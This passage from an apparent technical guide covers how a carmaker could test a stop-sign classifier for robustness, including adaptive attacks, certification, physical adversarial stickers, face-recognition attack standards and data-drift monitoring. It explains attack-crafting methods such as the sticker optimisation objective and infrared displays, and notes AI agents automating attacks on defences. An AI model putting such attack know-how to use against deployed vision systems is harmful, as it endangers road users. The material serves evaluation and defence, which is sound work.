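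One of the thirteen defences keeps only the largest values in each layer of the network and sets the rest to zero. A small change to the picture alters which values are kept, so the scores change abruptly and their slopes are useless to an attacker. An attacker can get round this by estimating the slope from the scores of many nearby pictures.

Other defences try to detect altered pictures by the unusual internal features they produce in the classifier. An attacker can evade such a detector by altering a picture of a stop sign until its internal features match those of a real photograph of a speed-limit sign.

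### Reading a recent defence paper

Guesmi and Shafique (2025), in *DRIFT*, place four small filters in front of an existing classifier and choose one at random for each pass. They train the filters so that their slopes point in different directions, which should leave little for an attacker to follow after averaging. These are their results for a ResNet-v2 classifier on ImageNet with a budget of 4/255:

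| Attack | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 84.66 |
| AutoAttack, unaware of the filters | 74.30 |
| AutoAttack with BPDA and averaging | 58.73 |
| AutoAttack with averaging only | 50.12 |

The 74.30% is not comparable with the RobustBench record of 62.12%, because the unaware attacker made the adversarial examples on the bare classifier and then tested them on the filtered one. Guesmi and Shafique call such results an upper bound. In their tests, an unaware PGD attack hardly distinguished a fairly useful defence from a nearly worthless one. The full version scored 76.19% under the unaware attack and 53.78% under an adaptive one, while a version trained without the terms that push the slopes apart scored 75.66% and 3.70%.

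50.12% is a better estimate than the 58.73% highlighted in the paper's text because it is lower. The filters' slopes can be computed exactly, so replacing them with BPDA's approximation probably just weakened the attack.

Even 50.12% may be far too high. The main adaptive tests averaged only five random draws per step. On another classifier, ViT-B/16, Guesmi and Shafique tried more:

| Random draws per step | 5 | 10 | 20 |
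|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under adaptive PGD (%) | 57.62 | 44.39 | 38.57 |

Accuracy was still falling when testing stopped, so the true accuracy of ViT-B/16 could be well below 38.57%. Five random draws miss at least one of the four filters about three quarters of the time. An attacker who knows there are only four filters could run each one once and calculate the exact average across them, which takes fewer passes than five draws. An independent evaluator should try that first.

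DRIFT passed several tests for gradient masking. Its gradients were neither tiny nor huge, they matched the measured changes in the loss, and a plot of the loss around one image was smooth. For that plot, Guesmi and Shafique averaged 128 random draws at each point. The filters may well have usable gradients, but an attack with five draws doesn't estimate them accurately.

The other numbers also need care. Every result for JPEG compression on ResNet-v2 is a multiple of 1/189, which suggests a test on only 189 pictures and a margin of error of about seven percentage points either way at 50% accuracy. One result shows 65.61% accuracy under attack, compared with 44.97% without one. Correctly measured accuracy can't be higher under attack, because the attacker can always leave a picture unchanged. The adversarially trained ResNet in the comparison scored 3.12%, whereas the adversarially trained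 ResNet-101 that Reznik and colleagues tested scored 42.2% at the same budget. DRIFT's advantage over adversarial training therefore depends on comparing it with a weak adversarially trained model.

The paper's new tests of older defences are more useful. Under adaptive AutoAttack, accuracy with JPEG compression fell to zero on all four classifiers, and accuracy with a defence that applies random blurs, noise and colour changes was at most 9.4%. DiffPure adds noise to a picture and then uses an image generator to remove it, which is meant to remove the attacker's changes too. On ResNet-v2, accuracy with DiffPure was 67.01% under unaware AutoAttack and 36.43% under PGD with averaging. Guesmi and Shafique did not have enough computer memory to calculate slopes through the whole generator, so DiffPure's true robust accuracy may be even lower.

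### AI agents as evaluators

Tramèr and colleagues concluded in 2020 that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated", because each defence needs its own attack. AI agents (language models that can write and run code) have since partly automated such attacks.

*AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) measures how well AI agents can break defences, using 51 implementations from real research code and 24 tidier ones from a self-study course. The agent receives a defence's code and 1,000 pictures, and must return altered pictures within a fixed budget. The defence counts as broken if accuracy falls below half its original value. In the paper's final version, the best group of agents broke 87% of the course defences but only 37% of the real ones. Claude Opus 4 alone broke 30% of the real ones and the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet 13%, although the two did almost equally well on the course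 defences.

Most of the failures had little to do with the quality of the defences. In tests from March 2025, the best agent got 31 of the 51 real defences running correctly, obtained gradients for 22 and completed a multi-step attack on 11. An agent that can't run the code hasn't tested the defence, so the carmaker should check how far the agent got before counting a failed attempt as evidence that the classifier is robust.

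The models in these tests are now old, and newer ones probably do better. In *Claudini* (2026), the attack algorithms that agents devised against language models outperformed more than 30 existing methods. The paper proposes this kind of automated search as the minimum standard for evaluating a defence. That seems sensible for image classifiers too, since the attempts in March 2025 cost less than four dollars per defence. But *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) notes that human experts routinely broke language-model defences that had withstood automated attacks. The carmaker could start with an agent and then pay an expert to attack the defences that survive.

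### The draft ISO clause

The clause on measuring adversarial robustness in ISO's draft standard 24029-3 has only two sentences. The first calls for a fixed maximum change, and the second lists methods that "can be used" to make the change, including FGSM and PGD.

A developer could follow this clause and get a meaningless result. The classifiers that overfitted to FGSM would do well in an FGSM test even though their robust accuracy was zero. Carlini and colleagues say that FGSM should never be the only attack in an evaluation. PGD is a better choice, but it would fail against the sign reader with rounded pixels, and it would greatly overstate DRIFT's robustness if the tester ignored the filters. The clause does not mention adaptive attacks, checks for gradient masking or what the attacker knows. It also lists "Mechanistic Interpretability techniques", methods for studying a network's internals,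 without explaining how they would produce an altered picture.

The clause is worded permissively, so a careful developer can do much more than it suggests. But a buyer would learn very little about resistance to attack from the words "tested in accordance with ISO/IEC 24029-3". A better clause would require at least one attack designed for the system under test, the results of the warning-sign checks, and a record of the attacks that failed. The carmaker can put these requirements in its own test plan now.

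### Proving a lower bound

To establish a lower bound, the tester has to prove that no change within the budget alters the label. According to ISO's draft, formal verification can be sound, meaning that its guarantees hold, but may fail to settle some cases. Statistical methods can find counterexamples but can't guarantee that there are none. ISO covers formal methods in a separate 2023 standard, ISO/IEC 24029-2.

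Interval bound propagation, a formal method, replaces each pixel value with the range of values an attacker could give it and calculates the resulting ranges layer by layer. For example, a tiny classifier might take two pixels as input, $x_1=0.6$ and $x_2=0.4$. Its first layer calculates $a=x_1+x_2$ and $b=x_1-x_2$, and the score for "stop sign" exceeds the score for "speed limit" by $m=a-b-0.5$.

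| | Budget 0.05 | Budget 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| $a$ | 0.9 to 1.1 | 0.8 to 1.2 |
| $b$ | 0.1 to 0.3 | 0 to 0.4 |
| $m$ | 0.1 to 0.5 | −0.1 to 0.7 |

At a budget of 0.05, the lead is positive over the whole range, so no attack can change the label. At 0.1, the range includes negative values and the proof fails, although the classifier is still safe because $a-b$ equals $2x_2$, which stays positive for any budget below 0.15. The method treats $a$ and $b$ as unrelated, so it cannot prove the classifier safe for budgets above 0.075.

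This looseness tends to build up from layer to layer, so developers have to train the network specially to keep the ranges narrow. Large networks also need a lot of memory and computing time.

### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing works with almost any network. The tester adds random noise to a picture many times, classifies each noisy copy, and takes the most common label as the output. The noise is Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma$. If at least a share $p$ of all possible noisy copies would get the winning label, and $p$ is above one half, no change with an L2 size below

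$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can alter the output. $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is the number of standard deviations below which a share $p$ of a normal distribution lies.

The formula describes the worst case, in which a flat boundary separates the noisy copies labelled "stop sign" from the rest. If 99% of the copies are on the stop-sign side, the original picture is 2.33 standard deviations from the boundary, and an attacker has to move it that far before half the copies fall on the other side and the winning label can change. With $\sigma=0.25$, the certified radius is 0.25 × 2.33, or about 0.58.

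For comparison, a change of 4/255 to every value of a 224 by 224 colour picture has an L2 size of

$$\frac{4}{255}\sqrt{150{,}528}\approx 6.1,$$

more than ten times the certified radius. If an attacker changes every value equally, a radius of 0.58 covers only about 0.4 of a brightness step on the scale from 0 to 255. At the same $p$, a radius of 6.1 would need noise with a standard deviation of 2.6, when the whole range from black to white is 1. A classifier could hardly be expected to read a sign through that.

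The tester can't know $p$ exactly, so they estimate a lower limit from a sample. If all of 100,000 noisy copies get the label "stop sign", the tester can be 99.9% confident that $p$ is at least 0.99993, which gives a radius of about 0.95. This is the largest radius possible with $\sigma=0.25$ and that many copies. At the 2,000 passes a second assumed earlier, certifying 1,000 stop signs would take about 14 hours. The guarantee applies only to the smoothed classifier, so the car would have to classify many noisy copies of every sign.

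Certified accuracy is the share of test pictures that the classifier labels correctly with a certificate of the required size. For a smoothed ResNet-50 on ImageNet, Guesmi and Shafique quote certified accuracies of 56% at an L2 radius of 0.5 and 20% at 3.0. DRIFT's accuracy under attack was 65.13% at 0.5, but they acknowledge that this doesn't mean DRIFT is more robust. Apart from sampling error, the smoothed classifier's true robust accuracy at 0.5 is at least 56%, while DRIFT's is at most 65.13% and could be much lower.

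### What a certificate is worth

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that certificates do not yet make a system secure and may even give users a false sense of security. Their main reason is that a certificate measures how far a picture is from a change of label, not whether its label is correct. If an attacker has already altered a stop sign so that 99% of its noisy copies are labelled "speed limit", smoothing will certify "speed limit" with the same radius of 0.58.

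The choice of norm can also mislead users. An L2 certificate of 0.58 covers a change of 0.58 to a single pixel value, but not a sticker that changes 2,500 pixels by 0.5 in all three colours, which has an L2 size of about 43. An attacker who can see the certificates also learns where not to look for adversarial examples, so Cullen and colleagues recommend showing certificates only to trusted users.

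*Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (2023) had already argued for certificates on the grounds that resistance to small changes is a minimum requirement for safety-critical uses, and that proofs end the cycle in which each new defence falls to a new attack. In response to a similar objection, Cullen and colleagues accept that a partial guarantee is still an improvement, but they expect the word "guarantee" to make users neglect other protections.

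The objection about wrong labels is strong for a car on the road, where nobody supplies the correct label, but much weaker for a test before release. In that test, the carmaker knows which pictures show stop signs and can count only certificates for the correct label. Carlini and colleagues point out that such certificates cover only the pictures tested. If the carmaker draws those pictures at random from the operating domain, it can still estimate the certified share for all stop signs there, within sampling error.

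The bigger problem for the carmaker's attack claim is that the radii in these examples are far too small. A budget of 8/255 corresponds to an L2 size of about 12. The carmaker's only evidence that an attacker "cannot" change the label of 90% of stop signs would therefore be that the attacks it tried had failed. It should either reword the claim to say which attacks it tried and how much effort it put into them, or choose a budget small enough that it can prove the claim.

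## Testing physical attacks on the deployed system

Part of the carmaker's attack claim concerns stickers covering up to 5% of a stop sign. Lighting, the lens, the sensor and image compression all affect how such a sticker appears in the picture. The car's software then has to find the sign and crop the picture before the classifier can label it. The car may compare the labels from several frames and check its map before it brakes or warns the driver, who may have seen the sign anyway. Each step can weaken an attack, but some also give attackers new opportunities.

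*Dynamic Deception* (2026) therefore separates model-level tests, which check only the recognition model's output, from system-level tests, which check what the car does. In its simulated traffic, pedestrians wear patterned T-shirts, and the system-level test checks whether the car comes to a complete stop.

### Making a sticker that works from a moving car

An adversarial patch is a printed pattern designed to make a vision model fail. *An Investigation of Visual Foundation Models Robustness* (Gupta and Passerone, 2025) lists patches and stickers among the most common physical attacks.

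A pattern designed for one photograph may fail in another. *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception* (Shrestha, Mahima and Perera, 2026) presents roof decals designed to hide vehicles from a drone's vision model. In simulation, the decals succeeded in all 24 pictures tested when each picture had its own decal, but a single decal designed for every vehicle and viewpoint succeeded in only 10.

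Attackers therefore optimise a pattern over the range of conditions they expect. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, looked for the pattern $\delta$ that minimises

$$\lambda\|M\cdot\delta\|_p+\mathrm{NPS}+\mathbb{E}_{x\sim X^V}\,J\big(f(x+T(M\cdot\delta)),\,y^*\big)$$

The mask $M$ confines the pattern to the sticker's area, and the first term keeps the change small. In the last term, $x$ is an image of the sign drawn from a collection $X^V$ covering many distances, angles and lighting conditions, and $T$ rotates and scales the sticker to match the sign in that image. $J$ is low when the classifier outputs the attacker's chosen label $y^*$. The collection included real photographs as well as simulated variations, because simulation can miss physical effects.

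The non-printability score (NPS) penalises colours that a printer can't produce. For each colour in the pattern, it multiplies together the distances from that colour to every printable colour, so the penalty is zero if the colour matches any of them.

Attackers often take the printable colours from a generic list, but printers differ. Shrestha and colleagues printed and scanned a chart of 216 colours and found that the printed colours were on average 46% less vivid than the requested ones. In repeated runs, a decal designed with only the measured colours worked better than one designed with generic colours on three of the vision models and worse on several others. A tester could therefore be wrong to assume that poor printing will protect the classifier.

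### The stop-sign experiments of 2017 and 2018

Eykholt and colleagues put black and white stickers on a real stop sign and photographed it from 15 combinations of distance and angle, up to 12 metres away and 60 degrees to the side. Their classifier labelled it "speed limit 45" in all 15 pictures. They then drove towards the sign at up to 20 miles an hour, filming it with a smartphone on the car, and the classifier gave that label in 84.8% of the sampled frames. Without the stickers, it labelled the same sign correctly in every frame.

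The researchers had cropped each picture by hand. When they used partly random crops that still contained most of the sign, the classifier gave the attacker's chosen label in about 70% of cases and a wrong label of any kind in about 90%. The second figure matters more for the carmaker's claim, because the carmaker counts any wrong label as a success for the attacker.

A car needs a detector, which finds and labels objects in the whole picture. Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017), in *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*, ran two standard detectors on the same videos. Both detected the altered signs about as well as normal ones. Lu and colleagues gave several possible reasons. Cropping closely to the sign and resizing the crop removes most of the effect of distance and angle, so the classifier had an unrealistically steady view. A detector's boxes are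 less accurate, so the stickers' position within the crop varies. Detectors also use more pixels per sign and can use the surroundings.

These are good reasons not to treat a classifier result as a system result, but the stickers had been designed to fool a different network. *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (2018) tested stickers designed to fool the detector YOLO v2, which missed the stop sign in 85.0% of indoor frames and 63.5% of outdoor ones.

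### Commercial traffic-sign readers

At the NDSS security conference in 2025, researchers presented the first large-scale test of physical attacks on commercial traffic-sign recognition systems. Some published attacks worked 100% of the time against certain functions of certain systems, but they did not generalise well to others, so overall success rates were much lower than expected.

One possible major reason is spatial memory, which is common in commercial systems. Once such a system has recognised a sign, it remembers the sign and its position, so an attacker who wants to hide a stop sign has to prevent recognition throughout the car's approach. Suppose the car sees a sign in five frames and the attack has the same, independent chance of success in each:

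| Success per frame | Hiding a sign, majority vote | Hiding a sign, with memory | Faking a sign, with memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 16% | 0.2% | 83% |
| 85% | 97% | 44% | Over 99.9% |

In this example, an attack that hides a sign fails if the system reads the sign correctly even once, while an attack that fakes a sign needs only one wrong reading to succeed. Majority voting lowers the success rate of attacks that fool less than half of the frames and raises it for those that fool more than half. However, real frames are not independent, because neighbouring frames look alike, and a real system may need several matching readings before it stores a sign. The carmaker should therefore measure the success rate over whole approaches to the sign rather than calculate it from single frames.

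Later stages of the driving system can also stop an attack. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites earlier work in which attacks that made a component fail more than 70% of the time had no effect on the complete driving system, which included tracking, planning and control. But it also cites work in which road-surface patches made cars with automated lane centring leave their lane within the driver's reaction time, so a supervising driver can't be counted on to correct the error.

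Some systems detect attacks by comparing the outputs of two models. In *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026), researchers drove a test vehicle towards a printed adversarial stop sign from 50 metres away. The car's object detector missed the sign at 25 and 20 metres, but a second model, which outlines objects, still found it, and the disagreement revealed the attack. Because the sign was designed to fool only the detector, a stronger physical test would use one designed to fool both models.

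### Attacks on the camera

Tests on stored pictures also leave out parts of the complete system, such as the camera lens. An attacker with access to the car can put a sticker on the lens instead of on a road sign, as in *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019). The sticker has a pattern of dots that is hard to notice in the camera's picture.

Cameras may also record infrared light that people can't see. *The Spectrum Strikes Back* (2026) tested a 30-centimetre infrared display in front of real signs at four distances from 5 to 20 metres. With the display in front of a stop sign, the most common wrong label from one of the classifiers, a ResNet-50, was "no vehicles" at every distance. The carmaker's 5% limit on stickers does not cover this attack, since nothing is stuck to the sign. To cover attacks on the camera, the carmaker needs a separate claim and may need a different remedy, such as a filter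 that blocks infrared light.

### Designing a trial

The carmaker should test the camera and software it will sell, including the detector, the compression and the memory. It also has to decide in advance what counts as a successful attack. A reasonable rule is that an attack succeeds if the car hasn't registered the stop sign by the last point at which it can brake comfortably.

This rule makes distance important. With the 1,500-pixel focal length used earlier, a stop sign 76 centimetres wide is 32 pixels across, the minimum in the operating domain, at about 36 metres from the camera. Stopping from 50 kilometres an hour with gentle braking of 3 metres per second squared takes about 32 metres, so the car has about a quarter of a second to read the sign before it must start braking. A sticker that works from 36 to 32 metres could be dangerous even if it fails closer up, while one that works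 only at 5 metres does little harm if the car has already read the sign. At 36 metres, however, a square sticker that covers 5% of the sign is only about six pixels wide, so fine patterns will be lost.

Published tests often use much shorter distances. In *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), researchers attached two printed bars to a real speed-limit sign and photographed it from 0.76 to 4.58 metres away. Four ordinary classifiers labelled the sign correctly in 6 of 16 cases, and versions trained to be more robust did so in 12. The improvement is encouraging, but the 16 cases came from one sign at four distances, and the researchers had not designed the bars to defeat the more robust versions.

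For each approach to the sign, the carmaker could vary and record the following:

| Condition | What to vary | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | From 36 metres down to 5 | Distance and width of the sign in pixels |
| Angle | Straight roads, bends and different lanes | Horizontal and vertical angle to the sign |
| Light | Sun, cloud, dusk and headlights | Brightness and exposure time |
| Printer | Two printers, with matt and glossy material | Colours measured on the finished sticker |
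| Frames | Several driving speeds | Label in every frame, the car's final decision and what it does |

Some recent studies have used parts of such a design. *Street-Legal Physical-World Adversarial Rim for License Plates* (2026) tested number plates in full sunlight, at dusk, under dim street lighting and with a camera flash at night, and logged distances and angles. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) ran 20 trials for each combination of distance and angle. However, according to *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (2025), physical evaluations are often unsystematic. It displays patches on a screen in a laboratory with controlled lighting, which makes comparisons between them fairer but leaves out the effects of printing, so the carmaker would still need to test printed stickers.

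The carmaker can use simulation to decide where to test. Pasting a flat picture of a sticker onto photographs is quick but can be misleading. Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *AdvScene*, built three-dimensional models of real scenes from photographs and then viewed an attacked object from many positions. They call the conditions in which an attack works its operational envelope. Their method's attack success rates were 99.30% consistent with physical tests in seven scenes, compared with 93.54% for pasted-on patches. The 93.54% is an average, and pasting was least reliable close to the object and at a steep angle, where it could predict a high success rate even though the real patch almost never worked.

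### Harmless stickers as controls

A sticker may cause a car to miss a stop sign just by hiding part of the word "STOP", whatever pattern is printed on it. To find out whether the pattern matters, the tester needs at least three versions of each sign: one without a sticker, one with a harmless sticker and one with the adversarial sticker. The two stickers should have the same size, shape, material and position. The tester should also vary the order of the runs, so that the adversarial sticker isn't always tested in evening light.

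Eykholt and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the classifier read the clean sign correctly from the same position. This excludes signs that the classifier would have misread anyway, but it doesn't show whether a plain sticker would have worked too. Shrestha and colleagues also subtracted the failure rate with a harmless decal of the same size. These are some of their simulated results for vehicles that each model had found without a decal:

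| Model | Missed with attack decal (%) | Missed with harmless decal (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FCN-R50 | 19.3 | 1.2 | 18.1 |
| CLIPSeg | 42.1 | 37.0 | 5.1 |
| FCOS | 5.3 | 4.9 | 0.4 |

Judged by the first column alone, the attack looks most effective against CLIPSeg, but the harmless decal caused most of those failures.

The measured effect of the attack pattern also depends on the control. On another model, SegFormer-B0, the attack decal had a success rate of 12.7%, compared with 0.1% for the harmless decal, which had an ordinary printed design, and 8.2% for a plain grey square of the same size. The pattern added 12.6 percentage points over the harmless decal but only 4.5 over the grey square. The carmaker should therefore use several harmless stickers as controls, such as a grey one, a white one and one with a random pattern.

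The difference in failure rate between the attack and the control helps engineers find the cause of a failure, but the carmaker's claim depends on the total failure rate. If a plain grey sticker makes the car miss a stop sign, an attacker can use one, so subtracting those failures would make the car look safer than it is.

### How many signs to test

The carmaker should drive up to each sign several times, but count the number of different signs tested, not the number of frames. To be 95% confident that a given method of making stickers fails on at least 90% of stop signs, it needs to test at least 29 randomly chosen signs and find no successful attack on any of them, because $0.9^{29}\approx 0.047$. It could put copies of these signs on a test track and design a separate sticker for each.

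A small trial with no successful attacks is weak evidence that a system is secure. Shrestha and colleagues tested printed decals on model cars and recorded no successful attacks, but the upper limit on the true success rate was still 13.3%, which at 95% confidence corresponds to about 21 trials. The physical test therefore could not rule out the 12.1% success rate that their simulation had predicted.

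### Face recognition and ISO/IEC 30107-3

Face recognition already has an international standard for testing the detection of presentation attacks, a kind of physical attack in which someone holds a photograph, screen or mask in front of the camera to deceive the system. The current edition of ISO/IEC 30107-3 (ISO/IEC, 2023) covers how to test the part of the system that detects these attacks and how to report the results. It also classifies known attack types.

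Testers measure two error rates. The attack presentation classification error rate (APCER) is the share of attacks that the detector accepts as genuine. The bona fide presentation classification error rate (BPCER) is the share of genuine attempts that it classifies as attacks. A detector that rejected every attempt would have an APCER of 0% and a BPCER of 100%, so neither figure means much without the other.

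Testers calculate the APCER separately for each type of attack. Suppose a detector accepts none of 100 printed photographs, one of 100 videos on a screen and 20 of 100 silicone masks. Its average error rate is 7%, but an attacker who can buy a mask has a 20% chance of deceiving it. The glossary on nlfnorm.cz, a Czech site about product standards, also lists an APCER for a given "attack potential", which in security testing means the effort and skill an attack requires.

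To get into someone else's account, an attacker also needs a mask that resembles the account holder closely enough to fool the face matcher, so neither rate is the chance of a successful break-in. The 2023 edition adds a measure called RIAPAR for the complete biometric system. According to ID R&D, which sells detection software, it is essentially the sum of the rate at which attackers get in and the rate at which the system turns away legitimate users. This makes it harder to advertise good security while hiding the inconvenience to users. But the sum gives both rates equal weight, so a bank that cares more about fraud than delays should look at them separately.

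An accredited laboratory is one that an outside body has checked is competent to do such tests. Accreditation makes the measured rates more trustworthy, but it isn't an approval of the product. The result applies to the version, devices and attacks that the laboratory tested. If none of 300 mask attacks succeeded, and the attacks were independent, the true success rate for such masks is probably below 1%. The result is much weaker evidence about a new kind of mask, or about the printed spectacle frames that *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification* (2019) describes as an attack on face recognition.

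The standard also excludes the security of the overall system and any attack that doesn't take place at the camera. An identity service that lets users upload photographs could therefore pass the test and still be vulnerable to an altered file. Before relying on a laboratory's report, the service should check which attacks the laboratory tried, read both error rates for the version it intends to use, and have the upload route tested separately.

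## Testing for data drift after deployment

The carmaker's drift claim covers the years after release, when the cameras, roads and traffic rules may change without anyone telling the team that looks after the classifier. The three kinds of drift leave different traces:

| What changes | Example | What a monitor can see |
|---|---|---|
| The images (covariate shift) | A software update makes the camera sharpen every picture | Different pictures, and often different scores |
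| The mix of classes (label shift) | Owners drive more on motorways, which have few stop signs | Fewer "stop sign" labels |
| The right label (concept drift) | A new law gives an existing sign another meaning | Nothing, until someone checks the labels |

A new mix of classes can lower overall accuracy even if the classifier is as accurate as before on each type of sign. Suppose it correctly classifies 99% of stop signs and 97% of speed-limit signs. Its overall accuracy is 98% when the two are equally common, but falls to 97.2% when only one sign in ten is a stop sign. The carmaker can calculate the new accuracy without new labels, but only if it knows the new mix and each type of sign still looks the way it did.

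### A drift test step by step

Most drift tests ask whether two sets of pictures could plausibly have come from the same source. For the sign reader, a test might go like this:

1. Choose a reference window, such as 1,000 pictures from a period when the carmaker had checked the classifier's accuracy.
2. Choose a current window, such as 1,000 pictures drawn at random from last month's driving.
3. Reduce each picture to a short list of numbers. These can be the classifier's 43 softmax scores or features from inside a network.
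4. Calculate a statistic that measures how much the two sets of numbers differ.
5. Compare the statistic with a threshold that it would rarely exceed by chance.
6. If it exceeds the threshold, take an action agreed in advance, such as labelling extra pictures.

As in the tests before release, each picture should show a different sign. The reference data also has to match the season. If the carmaker launches in July and always compares new pictures with those from July, it will get an alarm every winter.

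The length of the window determines which regular changes the test ignores. Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer (2024), in *Adversarial Attacks for Drift Detection*, looked for leaks in a water network by comparing successive windows of pressure readings. With one-day windows, the method detected weekends, when people use water differently, but with one-week windows it mainly detected the leak.

### The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test

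The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test compares one number at a time, such as the score for "stop sign". For every possible value $z$, it takes the share of pictures with a score of at most $z$ in each window, and finds the largest gap between the two shares:

$$D=\sup_z\,\big|F_{\text{ref}}(z)-F_{\text{cur}}(z)\big|$$

For large windows of $n$ and $m$ pictures, a test with a false-alarm rate of $\alpha$ raises an alarm if

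$$D>\sqrt{\tfrac12\ln\tfrac{2}{\alpha}}\;\sqrt{\frac{n+m}{nm}}$$

With 1,000 pictures in each window and a 5% false-alarm rate, the threshold is 1.358 × 0.0447, or about 0.061. But the sign reader has 43 scores, and if they were independent, testing each at 5% would give at least one false alarm 89% of the time. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by 43, which raises the threshold to about 0.086 and keeps the overall false-alarm rate at 5% or less, whether or not the scores are independent.

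Suppose 880 of the 1,000 reference pictures have a stop-sign score of at most 0.5. Owners then drive more on motorways, and 980 of the 1,000 current pictures score at most 0.5. The gap is at least 0.10, so the test raises an alarm, although the classifier may be classifying every sign correctly.

If stop signs make up 2% of the pictures in both windows and the classifier starts to misread all of them, the scores of only 20 pictures in 1,000 change. This adds at most 0.02 to any gap, so the test will probably not detect the problem. Lowering the threshold to 0.02 would require about 18,600 pictures per window. A better solution is to run a separate test on pictures from places where the car's map shows a stop sign.

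### Maximum mean discrepancy

Testing each feature separately can miss a change in how features relate to each other. For example, two features might have risen and fallen together in the reference window but now move in opposite directions, while the distribution of each stays the same. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) can detect this because it compares the distributions of whole feature vectors.

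It starts with a measure of how similar two pictures are, usually

$$k(x,y)=e^{-\|x-y\|^2/\sigma}$$

which is 1 for identical lists and close to 0 for very different ones. The constant $\sigma$ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. The statistic is

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2=\overline{k}_{\text{ref,ref}}+\overline{k}_{\text{cur,cur}}-2\,\overline{k}_{\text{ref,cur}}$$

where each bar is an average over pairs of pictures. If the average similarity is 0.60 within the reference window, 0.62 within the current window and 0.55 between them, the result is 0.60 + 0.62 − 1.10 = 0.12. Without drift, pictures from different windows should be about as similar as pictures from the same one, so the result should be near zero.

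To find out whether 0.12 is unusually large, the tester mixes the two windows, splits them at random into two new groups and recalculates the statistic, repeating this perhaps 999 times. If fewer than 5% of the random splits give a value of 0.12 or more, the test raises an alarm. Two windows of 1,000 pictures each give about two million pairs to compare, so MMD becomes slow to compute for large windows.

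### Which combination works best?

Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, made the comparison that later work on image drift builds on. They used two collections of small pictures, CIFAR-10 and the handwritten digits of MNIST, and simulated ten kinds of shift, including noise, rotation, missing classes and adversarial examples made with FGSM. For most of these they varied the strength and altered 10%, 50% or all of the pictures. They then tried several ways of reducing the pictures to numbers and several statistics, with a false-alarm rate of 5%. These are some of the shares of shifts detected:

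| Numbers compared and test | 10 pictures (%) | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier's softmax scores, KS | 19 | 47 | 70 | 79 |
| Raw pixels, KS | 3 | 36 | 54 | 72 |
| Features from an untrained network, MMD | 20 | 43 | 61 | Not tested |
| Network trained to tell the two windows apart | 1 | 21 | 51 | 67 |

The best method overall was one of the simplest because it needs only the deployed classifier's scores. Rabanser and colleagues were surprised that separate KS tests did about as well as MMD despite the heavy correction for multiple tests.

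The averages combine very different results. With 1,000 pictures, the KS test on softmax scores detected 87% of the shifts with strong noise, 40% of those with missing examples of one class and 10% of those with weak noise. It also detected 84% of the shifts that affected every picture, but 54% of those that affected one picture in ten. A carmaker whose new camera is in 10% of its cars should therefore test the pictures from those cars separately.

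### Drift without harm

Some of the shifts that Rabanser and colleagues detected were harmless. In one experiment, the reference pictures showed objects from one side and the current pictures from the other. The tests detected the change, but the classifier's accuracy did not fall. The researchers also found a harmless difference between MNIST's official training and test sets, partly because the sixes lean differently.

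In a larger example from hospitals, Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, studied 239,235 chest X-rays taken in Ontario from 2016 to 2020. Their classifier looked for 14 conditions, and they tested for drift by applying MMD to its outputs and image features together. The test detected the arrival of COVID-19 after a delay. The classifier's AUROC, a measure of how well its scores separate patients with a condition from those without it, hardly changed.

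This does not show that the classifier was safe to use on COVID patients, because COVID-19 wasn't one of its labels. Software extracted the labels from radiologists' reports, and drift can affect that software too. Scores for individual conditions moved more than the average did, so a hospital that monitors only the average may miss a problem with one condition.

The study also shows that a test can need many images. With 4,000 X-rays per window, the combined test detected a 5% increase in patients aged 18 to 35, but it didn't detect an increase in patients over 65 until it reached 30%. With 500 per window, it never detected an increase in male patients, even one of 50%. A small clinic might need months to collect 4,000 X-rays.

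Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026), in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, showed more directly that drift need not cause harm. They changed the internal features of two chest X-ray classifiers in directions that the final layer ignores, so none of the 18 outputs changed. A monitor that compared features raised an alarm in all six trials, while a monitor that compared outputs raised none. The feature monitor correctly detected a change, but that change could not have affected any diagnosis.

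They then altered the X-rays themselves in 30 ways, such as blurring or darkening them. The feature monitor raised an alarm in 97% of cases and the output monitor in 52%. The average change in the predicted probabilities was the best guide to how much worse those probabilities became. A feature-based statistic was the best guide to two other measures of harm, including how much worse the classifier ranked patients. The two classifiers were mediocre on these X-rays and failed the researchers' quality requirement, but the difference between feature and output alarms also appeared with two better classifiers.

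The carmaker could monitor both the sign reader's features and its outputs. A feature alarm is a reason to investigate the cameras, while an output alarm is a stronger reason to check the labels.

### Estimating accuracy without labels

Labels are expensive, so researchers have tried to estimate accuracy from the classifier's confidence. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues proposed one such method, average thresholded confidence (ATC), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022). Suppose the sign reader gets 2% of its validation pictures wrong. The carmaker finds the confidence level that 2% of those pictures fall below, say 0.71. If 5% of January's pictures fall below 0.71, the estimated accuracy for January is 95%.

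In the paper's experiments, ATC's estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods. But the paper also proves that no method can work for every kind of drift, because the same unlabelled pictures can be consistent with different accuracies. After concept drift, for example, the estimate stays the same while the true accuracy falls.

*ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested ten such methods on 29 datasets. For each dataset, it measured how well each method ranked many models by accuracy, using a rank correlation where 1 is perfect and 0 is useless. The "agreement" method in the table uses how often models give the same answer.

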